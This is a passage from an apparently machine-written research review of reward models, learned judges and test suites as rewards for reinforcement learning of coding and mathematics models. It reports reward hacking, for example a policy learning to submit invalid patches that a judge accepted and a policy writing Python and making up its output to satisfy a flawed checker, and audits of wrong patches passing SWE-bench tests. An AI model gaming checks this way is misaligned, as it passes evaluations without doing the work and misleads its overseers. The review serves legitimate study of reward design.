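Before these runs, Shum and colleagues had compared two early reward models, A and B. When used to choose among finished attempts, A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. But when they were used as training rewards, the policy improved steadily with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

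An invented example shows how this can happen. Two judges score the same six rollouts, of which three are correct:

| Rollout | Correct? | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | no | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | no | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | no | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both judges give rollout 1 the highest score, so best-of-N selection succeeds with either. Reinforcement learning, however, uses every score. The second judge's average score is 0.55, so the update makes the correct rollouts 2 and 3 less likely and the wrong rollouts 4 and 5 more likely.

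AUC ("area under the curve") measures this kind of error. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has nine such pairs. The first judge orders all nine correctly, for an AUC of 1, and the second orders five correctly, for an AUC of 0.56. Guessing would give 0.5. Reward model A had an AUC of 0.764 and B had 0.669, so A misordered about 24 pairs in 100 and B about 33.

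Expected calibration error measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. Researchers sort rollouts into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of rollouts that succeeded, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of rollouts. If a judge scores 50 rollouts at 0.9 and 30 of them succeed, and scores another 50 at 0.2 and 10 succeed, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. The measured error was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

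Reward models that are almost equally good at choosing among attempts can differ widely in calibration. Shum and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures in the training data. With the mix that worked best for choosing among Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, the chosen attempts solved 71.8% of tasks and the calibration error was 0.299. With another mix, they solved 71.0% and the error was only 0.121. Calibration also kept improving after selection had levelled off, with the error falling from 0.137 at 25,000 training rollouts to 0.067 at 100,000.

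They offer a mathematical reason why calibration should matter. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each rollout shifts the policy in proportion to the rollout's reward. They argue that if the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the rollouts that score 0.7 are correct, for example, then using the score in place of true correctness gives the same update on average. This also requires that a rollout's score capture everything about it that bears on whether it is correct. A judge that gave every rollout 0.5 when half of them succeed would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

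Calibration across tasks may not matter at all for methods like GRPO. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge scores every rollout for a task too high or too low by the same amount, subtracting the group's mean removes the error. The policy needs accurate score differences between rollouts for the same task. The AUC figures for A and B pool rollouts from all 500 tasks, so a judge can raise its AUC by recognising easy tasks. That does not help GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task.

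The comparison between A and B also doesn't isolate either measure, because their training data differed. Both learned from 20,000 rollouts, but A's came from several policies and task collections, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from Claude attempting tasks from one collection, with four failures for every success. B might have failed because it was trained only on Claude's rollouts and then had to score the Qwen policy's. Still, the experiment shows that best-of-N results are an unsafe basis for choosing a training reward, as did the CodeScaler experiments on self-contained problems.

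A reward model can also become less accurate when the policy changes. Yao and colleagues used SWE-RM to choose among eight attempts by each of two newer models. Its choices solved 61.6% of tasks with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 67.6% with Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 58.6% and 64.5% for random choices. These gains of about 3 points were smaller than SWE-RM's original gains of 7.6 and 10.4 points, although it originally had 32 attempts to choose from.

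### Other rewards that keep the tests

Two later projects support SWE-RM's main result. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to score each rollout against a checklist written for that issue. The checklist might name the files the agent should change, or penalise repeated checks that achieve nothing. *SWE-TRACE* added this score to the test result, with a fixed margin so that every rollout that passed the tests earned more than any that failed.

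In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the policy itself compare pairs of its own failed rollouts for a task and judge which had made more progress, instead of training a separate reward model. Those comparisons moved the reward for a failure up or down by at most 0.15, while a pass still earned 1.

The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified. The starting models and training tasks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

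| Project | Policy | Tests alone | Tests and judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | 30B | 51.8 | 54.8 | +3.0 |
| Han and colleagues | 4B | 36.2 | 38.9 | +2.7 |
| Han and colleagues | 30B | 61.1 | 63.5 | +2.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | +2.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | +2.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | +1.1 |

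The smallest of these gains is within the noise. The score of the 32B tests-only policy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three evaluations. (Han and colleagues also list 62.0% as the result of reinforcement learning with SWE-RM, but that figure comes from choosing the best of 32 attempts.)

As a control, Wu and colleagues added random rewards of the same size. The 14B policy then solved 30.9% of the tasks, almost the same as with tests alone, so the content of the judgements mattered and not just the extra variation. Ranking only the failures worked as well as ranking both failures and passes, and better than ranking only the passes. But the judge could see the project's real fix for each training task, and part of the gain may come from that extra information.

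### Training without running the tests

Sun and colleagues replaced execution during training with two models. The first predicted what the agent's commands would print. The second took the patch, the tests and the real fix as input, then predicted a test report and a pass or fail result. Reinforcement learning in this simulated setting raised a 32B policy's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.0% to 55.0% and a 4B policy's from 25.6% to 30.0%. They did not run the same reinforcement learning with real tests, so these gains show that the method works but not how it compares with training on real execution.

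The 32B version of the judge agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of rollouts. A version that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much less accurate, and training with it failed. After about 20 steps, the rollouts became very short as the policy learned to submit invalid patches that the judge accepted.

Yao and colleagues challenge tests most directly. They stopped each rollout after 40 steps and used a judge's score for the unfinished work as the reward. Qwen 3.5 9B trained this way averaged 51.6% on held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% when trained on complete rollouts with test results. Their method also used about half as many tokens during reinforcement learning. A policy trained on test results but updated only on the first 40 steps reached 49.8%, so stopping early does not explain the lead by itself.

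The judge still depended on tests indirectly, because a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written the scoring criteria for each task by comparing earlier rollouts that passed with ones that failed. In preliminary experiments, criteria that a weaker model wrote without those results could not match the tests. Each policy trained on only 250 tasks, and the tests-only run stopped improving early, so the lead of 1.9 points might be smaller with more tasks.

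During training, the judge's ranking agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of pairs in which one rollout passed and the other failed. This is lower than the AUC of reward model B, whose training run collapsed, though the two figures measure different things. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because the judge never saw how the rollouts ended. Yao and colleagues do not determine how much of the rest was the judge's error and how much was useful information that the tests missed.

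Other teams have proposed learned judges for training but have mainly reported results for other uses. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents its judge as a possible reward for reinforcement learning, but the gains it highlights come from choosing among attempts, stopping early and selecting training data. Given the experience with reward model B, those gains are weak evidence of how the judge would perform as a reward.

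The Qwen team itself has kept tests as the main reward for repository tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, published six months after SWE-RM, it used a learned judge to check the tasks instead of the rollouts. The judge explored each project and removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

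## Do learned judges beat answer checkers in mathematics?

Answer checkers fail mainly by rejecting correct answers written in a form they do not recognise. In the most detailed comparison, a reward model used alone beat the checker as often as it lost to it. Learned judges have done better when used with the reference answer, either to rank rollouts within the groups the checker marks correct and incorrect, or to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference.

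### Correct answers that checkers reject

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sorted such rejections into 31 kinds. These are three of their examples:

| Reference answer | Policy's answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | an interval against an inequality |
| 2^(−2/3), 8 | 8, 1/∛4 | the order, and how the root is written |
| A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | the wording |

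To find out how common these errors are, the researchers had a 7B DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, then checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two language models compared each of these with the reference answer, and a rejection counted as a false negative only if both judged the answer correct. This happened for 87,000 answers, or 38.5% of the rejections. The abstract gives 38.5% as a share of all responses, but 87,000 is only about 9% of the roughly one million responses. The researchers also reviewed 200 of the false negatives by hand and disagreed with the language models on one.

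Some of the 31 kinds are debatable, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. A strict grader would mark these wrong, so the count depends partly on how much rounding a problem allows.

Xu and colleagues then trained two 7B Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems and re-examined the rollouts with language models. On average, about 20% of the rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, the checker rejected every rollout for half of the problems, while the language models rejected every rollout for only 35%. In the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the policy had found a correct solution at least once but got no training signal from it. In groups where the checker accepted some rollouts, penalizing the wrongly rejected ones does little harm if the policy just learns to write its answers in a form the checker accepts, but it does more harm if the policy abandons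 a sound method.

The paper also includes a proof that false negatives slow learning, but its measurements are better evidence. The proof equates learning with how far the policy moves in one step, and it assumes without justification that the gap in success rate between training with and without false negatives is the same at consecutive steps.

### Strict checkers and a lenient reward model

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, measured how several checks handle answers of this sort. It used HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues had chosen for causing false negatives. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses.

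The checks included three rule-based checkers, a mathematics reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) that scores a solution without seeing the reference answer, and a 1.5B judge from *General-Reasoner* (2025) that reads the reference and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Recall is the share of correct answers that a check accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

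| Check | Recall | False-positive rate | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Rules: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Rules: math_verify, as built into a training framework | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| 1.5B judge with the reference | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 5 or more | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |

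These rates imply that about 386 of the responses were correct and 364 wrong. The strictest checker accepted only about 39 of the correct ones. At the lower threshold, the reward model accepted about 354 correct answers but also 169 wrong ones. Better rules raised recall from 10.1% to 68.4% without accepting any wrong answers. The best rule-based checker was the most accurate of all, even on problems chosen to expose such checkers' weaknesses, and it beat the learned judge on both measures.

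GRPO does not use thresholds, so Tao and colleagues also computed the AUC separately for each problem, using rollouts from one training step and treating the checker's verdicts as ground truth. The median was 0.92 and the mean 0.79. For 13.7% of the problems, the AUC was between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the reward model ranked the rollouts about as well as random ordering would.

### HERO: ranking within the checker's classes

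The method that Tao and colleagues built on these findings, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), lets the checker separate accepted from rejected rollouts and uses the reward model only to rank the rollouts within each class:

R = −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min), if the checker rejects the answer

R = 1 − α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min), if the checker accepts it

Here s is the reward model's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores among the rollouts in the same class. The constant α sets how far the score can move the reward. With α at 0.1, rejected answers earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. (The original formula allows a different constant for each class, but the experiments use the same value for both.)

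The table applies the formula to four invented rollouts, with α = 0.1. If a class has only one rollout, the fraction is zero and that rollout gets the lowest reward for its class.

| Rollout | Checker | Score s | HERO reward | Advantage from checker | Advantage from HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | 4 | 0.900 | +1.73 | +1.70 |
| 2 | rejects | 6 | 0.100 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| 3 | rejects | 1 | −0.025 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
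| 4 | rejects | −2 | −0.100 | −0.58 | −0.80 |

Suppose rollout 2 is a correct answer that the checker rejected because of its unfamiliar format. HERO halves the penalty on rollout 2 but still makes that answer less likely, so in a mixed group the method reduces the effect of a false negative without correcting it. If the checker had also rejected rollout 1, the four advantages would be +0.58, +1.24, −0.41 and −1.40, and HERO would reinforce rollout 2 the most.

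Keeping the classes apart seems to matter. Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two rewards, with three sets of weights. The best of these scored 58.7 on easily checked tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, while HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference to HERO, which then scored 62.8 and 71.4.

### Results for two policies and three training sets

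The experiments used two policies, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. The team first fine-tuned each on 2,000 solutions that the base model had written, then ran GRPO on 2,000 problems that were all easy to check, all hard to check, or half of each. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the average on four tests with easily checked answers, graded by rules. The second is the average on two tests with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded against the reference.

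| Policy | Training problems | Before GRPO | Reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | easily checked | 48.2 / 47.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | hard to check | 48.2 / 47.1 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | mixed | 48.2 / 47.1 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | easily checked | 33.3 / 27.0 | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
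| OctoThinker-8B | hard to check | 33.3 / 27.0 | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | mixed | 33.3 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all 12 comparisons and leads on 34 of the 36 individual results. The reward model beats the checker in six comparisons and loses to it in six. With Qwen3-4B, the checker wins 58.3 to 56.4 on the easily checked tests after training on easily checked problems. After training on hard-to-check problems, the checker loses 47.4 to 55.1, and the policy trained with it ends up slightly worse than before GRPO. That policy's score on the Minerva test falls from 39.1 to 28.7.

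The 55.1 may be unreliable. Qwen3-4B trained with the reward model has identical results on all four easily checked tests after training on hard-to-check problems and after training on mixed problems, probably because of a copying error in one of the rows. A separate plot shows that training on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone drove MATH500 accuracy to nearly zero by step 150. If the 55.1 belongs to that training set at all, it must come from an earlier point or another run.

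The label "hard to check" is also imprecise, because the set probably contains many problems that are just difficult. Tao and colleagues generated a solution to each problem and put the problem in the hard-to-check pool if the checker rejected that solution, whether the answer was wrong or had an awkward format.

This may explain why the easily checked problems were so much better for training Qwen3-4B. Trained on those with the checker alone, it scored 58.3 and 57.1, slightly higher than the 56.8 and 56.5 it reached with HERO on the hard-to-check ones. Choosing easily checked problems thus helped this policy more than adding a reward model to hard-to-check ones. OctoThinker showed the opposite pattern. Xu and colleagues also found a benefit from hard-to-check problems. With the same checker, their two policies scored 58.6 and 62.7 on HardVerify-Math after training on such problems, compared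 with 53.0 and 55.8 after training on easily checked ones.

HERO's lead over the checker comes partly from tuning. The team tried three values of α for Qwen3-4B, and for the easily checked and mixed sets, the main results use the value that scored best on the same tests. On the easily checked set, the three values gave 62.0, 60.3 and 59.4, so the worst value cuts the lead from 3.7 points to 1.1. It is also unclear which checker the baseline used, because the results table lists the one with 68.4% recall, but the appendix lists the library with 38.6%.

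HERO also learned faster. In the training curves from the 2026 conference version by Tao and colleagues, its accuracy on MATH500 passed 80% by step 30, while the checker-only run took about 300 steps to reach that level. The curves start at 72.8% and 69.2% even though both runs began from the same model, so gaps of a few points may be noise, but noise is less likely to explain a tenfold difference in speed. In the same version, Tao and colleagues attribute much of HERO's benefit to groups in which the checker gives every rollout the same verdict. Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones.

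### Does HERO's weight for each problem have any effect?

HERO also multiplies the reward of every rollout for a problem by a weight from 0.4 to 3. The weight is larger when the reward model's scores for that problem are more spread out. The aim is to learn more from problems whose rollouts differ in quality.

Standard GRPO cancels this weight. If every reward in a group is multiplied by w, the mean and the standard deviation are also multiplied by w:

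(w rᵢ − w μ) / (w s) = (rᵢ − μ) / s

A problem with a weight of 3 then has almost the same influence as one with a weight of 0.4. The weight makes a real difference only if the training code skips the division by the standard deviation or applies the weight after it.

Tao and colleagues do not mention the division in their published settings. They used the verl framework, and according to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, turning the division off requires a separate setting, which implies that it is on by default. Applying the weight to the advantages would work, but their formula applies it to the reward, even though the section is headed "Variance-aware advantage reweighting".

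Switching off the division would create another problem. When the checker rejects every rollout and α is 0.05, all the rewards lie within 0.1 of each other, or within 0.3 after the largest weight is applied. Without the division, the reward model would have little influence in these groups, which are where HERO is supposed to help most.

Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised the average on easily checked tests from 60.8 to 62.0 and the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2, a gain of only about ten problems out of 250. If they followed the formula and the default settings, both gains must be random variation between runs. Most of HERO's lead over the checker does not depend on the weight, since the unweighted version also beat the checker's scores of 58.3 and 61.0.

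### Judges that read the reference answer

Another approach keeps a pass/fail reward but compares the answer with the reference less literally. The judge takes the problem, the reference and the policy's final answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. This is much easier than solving the problem, so a small model can do it.

TinyV is a learned judge that Xu and colleagues made by fine-tuning a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong, labeled by larger language models. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which keeps the extra computation to about 6%. Training with a version that wrote out its reasoning before judging gave similar results but took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

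Two policies were trained on 5,000 problems, one with the checker alone and one with the checker and the judge. Each pair of figures gives their results in that order.

| Policy | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 / 68.7 | 72.4 / 73.4 | 44.6 / 43.4 | 31.7 / 32.4 | 51.8 / 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.7 / 69.1 | 79.8 / 80.8 | 48.2 / 53.0 | 38.0 / 37.0 | 57.2 / 60.0 |

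Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math. Without that test, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The team chose both the test and the training problems because they tend to cause false negatives, so the large gains came under conditions that favour the judge. The other three tests may understate the judge's value, because Prime Verifier graded them. Training with the judge puts less pressure on a policy to use the formats that Prime Verifier accepts, and the policy loses points for correct answers in other formats.

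Tao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with other rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B with the 1.5B judge from General-Reasoner and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that they simply prompted to compare answers. Each pair again gives the average on easily checked tests, then on hard-to-check tests.

| Training problems | Checker | 1.5B judge | Prompted 7B model | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
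| Easily checked | 58.3 / 57.1 | 58.6 / 58.4 | 58.1 / 62.5 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 53.8 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.1 / 59.0 | 58.0 / 63.3 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

On the easily checked tests, the judges had almost no advantage over the checker after training on easily checked problems, where the checker makes few mistakes. After training on hard-to-check problems, they led it by 6.4 and 8.2 points. The prompted model gives only pass/fail verdicts, yet its 55.6 is close to the reward model's 55.1. This suggests that the reward model beat the checker mostly by accepting correct answers that the checker rejected, not through its finer scores. HERO's lead over both judges is largest on easily checked problems, so it needs another explanation.

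### Outside mathematics

Such judges matter more in fields where answers are phrases or sentences. *General-Reasoner* used its judge to train on about 230,000 questions from many subjects and reports gains of roughly 10% on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to *RLPR* (2025), General-Reasoner's developers distilled the judge from Google's Gemini 2.0, so some of its ability to recognize equivalent answers comes from a much larger model.

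In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B judge for subjects including medicine, chemistry and economics. They found that different language models mostly agree on whether an answer is right, provided an expert has written the reference answer. The policy trained with their judge outperformed much larger models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, on free-form questions. This shows that the training worked, but not how the judge compares with a rule-based checker.

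Some researchers train with reference answers but no judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains the policy to raise its probability of generating the reference answer. This method matched or beat training with a judge on several tests, and it avoids the extra memory a second model needs and the risk that the policy learns to fool the judge. Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, also uses likelihoods to guide training, and reports the best overall results among the reinforcement learning methods compared on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

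All of these methods still need a correct reference answer. A judge that compares answers can match 1/∛4 to 2^(−2/3), but if the reference is wrong, it will reject a correct answer and accept one that repeats the mistake. Xu and colleagues found three problems with wrong reference answers while checking for false negatives. TinyV also checks only the final answer, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. The training loop calls it only after a rejection, so it can't correct false positives.

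## How can a model trained on test results be more accurate than the tests?

DeepSeek's team trained a reward model because they considered their test results noisy. For this to help, the reward model has to correct some of the mistakes in its training labels. It can when tests err in different ways on different problems, because those mistakes partly cancel out. If every test suite makes the same mistake, the reward model learns it as if it were right. Test suites contain many errors, and fixing them can improve training, but CodeScaler's results give only weak support to the idea that reward models outperform tests because of these errors.

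### How accuracy affects training

Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, of which 20 are correct. A weak test suite accepts all 20 correct programs and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. A judge accepts 18 of the correct programs and 8 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Test suite | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of correct programs accepted) | 20/20 = 1.00 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (share of wrong programs accepted) | 24/80 = 0.30 | 8/80 = 0.10 |
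| Gap between the two rates | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Precision (share of accepted programs that are correct) | 20/44 = 45% | 18/26 = 69% |

The judge misses two correct programs but has the larger gap and the higher precision. The gap matters more for training. With a pass/fail reward, a program's average reward equals its chance of acceptance, so under the test suite correct programs earn 1.00 on average and wrong ones 0.30. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both, which leaves the difference of 0.70 unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, s:

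average advantage of correct programs − average advantage of wrong programs = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / s

The suite accepts 44% of the programs, so s is √(0.44 × 0.56), or about 0.50, and the difference in advantage between correct and incorrect programs is 1.41. For the judge, s is about 0.44 and the difference is 1.82, which is about 29% larger. A perfect check would give a difference of 2.5.

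High precision alone does not make a judge better than the suite. A judge that accepted only five programs, all of them correct, would have a precision of 100% but a gap of only 0.25. Its difference in advantage would be 1.15, less than the suite's.

The gap also helps to compare the mathematics checks that Tao and colleagues measured. At its stricter threshold, their reward model had a gap of 0.50, larger than the gaps of two rule-based checkers (0.10 and 0.37) but smaller than that of the best rule-based checker (0.68).

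### How often tests are wrong

Recent audits have found errors in both directions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, with roughly a hundred extra tests per problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had language models attack SWE-bench Verified with wrong patches, and examined patches from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym that developers had used to train coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from real software projects.

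| Tests | Finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Passing programs that fail the extra tests | 15.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the real fix | 22.4% or 57.8% |
| SWE-smith | Passing patches that are wrong | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | Passing patches that are wrong | 5.4% |
| SWE-Gym | Passing patches that are wrong | 26.1% |
| SWE-Gym | Tasks with a test that rejects a correct fix | 55% |

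None of these figures is a false-positive rate like the one in the worked example. The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on both the tests and how often the policy is right. In the example, that share was 55%, although the false-positive rate was 30%.

The SWE-bench Verified figure also depends on which model attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These results show that such patches exist, but they don't show that a policy in training would write them.

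The figures for wrong patches use different definitions of "wrong". Rajan counted a patch as wrong if its result differed from the real fix's on a case the issue describes and a language model judged the difference to be an error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted patches that broke something that had worked before. The extra tests on MBPP also give some wrong results. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed those tests during one model's training and could confirm only 48% as wrong.

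Many of SWE-Gym's false negatives come from tests that check details that aren't in the issue, such as a private function or the exact wording of a message. Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted a false negative only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that a language model classified as reasonable.

Human screening has not solved the problem. People checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, but an OpenAI audit cited by Rajan found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A few months later, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

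### When wrong rewards slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the gap between the two rates, which they call J, affects a whole training run. If p is the probability that the policy writes a wrong program for a given problem, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / s) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is above zero, wrong programs become rarer, and errors in the reward only slow this down. At zero the policy does not improve, and below zero wrong programs take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly corrupting the rewards of a 3B Qwen model trained on Python problems, and learning did reverse where J crossed zero.

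Their theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect rewards, but less evidence supports this. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, these policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. They also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

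*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found more tolerance for wrong results when training Qwen3-8B on MBPP with the test results of whole groups flipped at random. With 20% of groups flipped, the average test reward stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890, though the confidence interval allows a loss of nearly three points. At 40% it dropped substantially. A flipped group pushes the policy in exactly the opposite direction, so 20 flipped groups in 100 cancel out 20 correct ones and leave 60% of the original signal. Flipping individual rollouts did more damage, and at a rate of 10% the best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

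Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy returned to a problem. A real test suite makes the same mistake every time, so the policy can learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such repeated mistakes with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and an exact checker altered to make specific errors. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid that format, and training was only delayed.

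Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with an exact checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy switched to writing Python code and making up its output. Egashira and colleagues saw collapse even when very few wrong answers passed at the start. J is high at the start of such a run and falls as the policy learns which wrong answers pass, so measuring the checker's accuracy before training does not reveal the danger.

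Ordinary test suites may be less open to tricks of this kind. Zhang trained a 1.5B Qwen model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, with five runs of each. Reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but the policies differed by only 0.2 points on held-out problems (95% upper bound 0.75). False positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs throughout. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had no single wrong program to converge on. Untrained models made the same kinds of mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results, but exploits might still appear with larger models or longer runs.

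Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that false negatives hurt the training of software-repair agents. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, three times on each set. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference, but the benchmarks' own tests also miss such errors, so they might not show an improvement.

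Even if test suites are reliable on average, errors in the tests for a single task can reverse what a model learns from it. In one SWE-Gym task, the tests require a change to a second interface that isn't mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change and earned no reward. The only rewarded attempt also changed the second interface.

Removing tasks that the policy never solves does not fix this. In the original training set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the policy sometimes solved. But a group in which every rollout fails already has no effect on GRPO. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the flawed-task groups that affected training. A policy trained on the filtered set did no better on average than one trained on the original set.

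### When a reward model can outdo its labels

Suppose 1,000 training problems all involve lists that may contain duplicates, like the second-largest-value problem. The test suites for 700 of them include a list with duplicates, and the other 300 don't. Programs that mishandle duplicates therefore fail the tests on 700 problems and pass them on 300.

A network that memorized the results would repeat all 300 errors. But a network that learned the general pattern would associate the bug with failure and give programs containing it low scores, even on the 300 problems whose tests missed it. On those problems, the network would be more accurate than the tests.

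CodeScaler's training method makes this easier because it pairs passing programs with failing ones. On the 700 problems, a correct program can be paired with one that has the bug, and the correct one is always labeled better. On the other 300, both programs pass, so they never form a pair. The missing tests remove useful evidence but add little false evidence. A judge like SWE-RM, which predicts whether each rollout passes, would learn that programs with this bug have about a 30% chance of passing, so it would still score them well below correct ones.

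If none of the 1,000 suites includes duplicates, programs with the bug pass every suite, so the reward model can't learn from the labels to score them lower. More data of the same kind would not help. The reward model must also be able to recognize the bug from the code, which may be one reason the smallest version of CodeScaler did worse than the tests.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues give an example of a gap in tests that probably recurs across a dataset. In one rStarCoder problem, programs must count the ways to arrange a flowerbed for an input n between 3 and 30, but the tests stop at n = 9. A program that tries the possibilities one by one passes every test. It explores about 33,000 paths when n is 9 but would have to explore roughly 10¹⁷ when n is 30, so it would run out of time. rStarCoder sets expected outputs by majority rule, which makes such gaps likely because machine-written solutions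 tend to disagree on hard inputs. A reward model trained on such tests could easily learn that slow programs are acceptable.

A judge that only imitates the tests cannot correct them. Plesner and colleagues gave language models each program and its tests and asked them to predict which tests would pass. Training on a 30B judge's predictions reached a best reward of 0.871, and training on a 4B judge's predictions reached 0.704, compared with 0.900 for running the tests. The judges added their own mistakes and could not find bugs that the tests missed.

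### Repairing the tests instead

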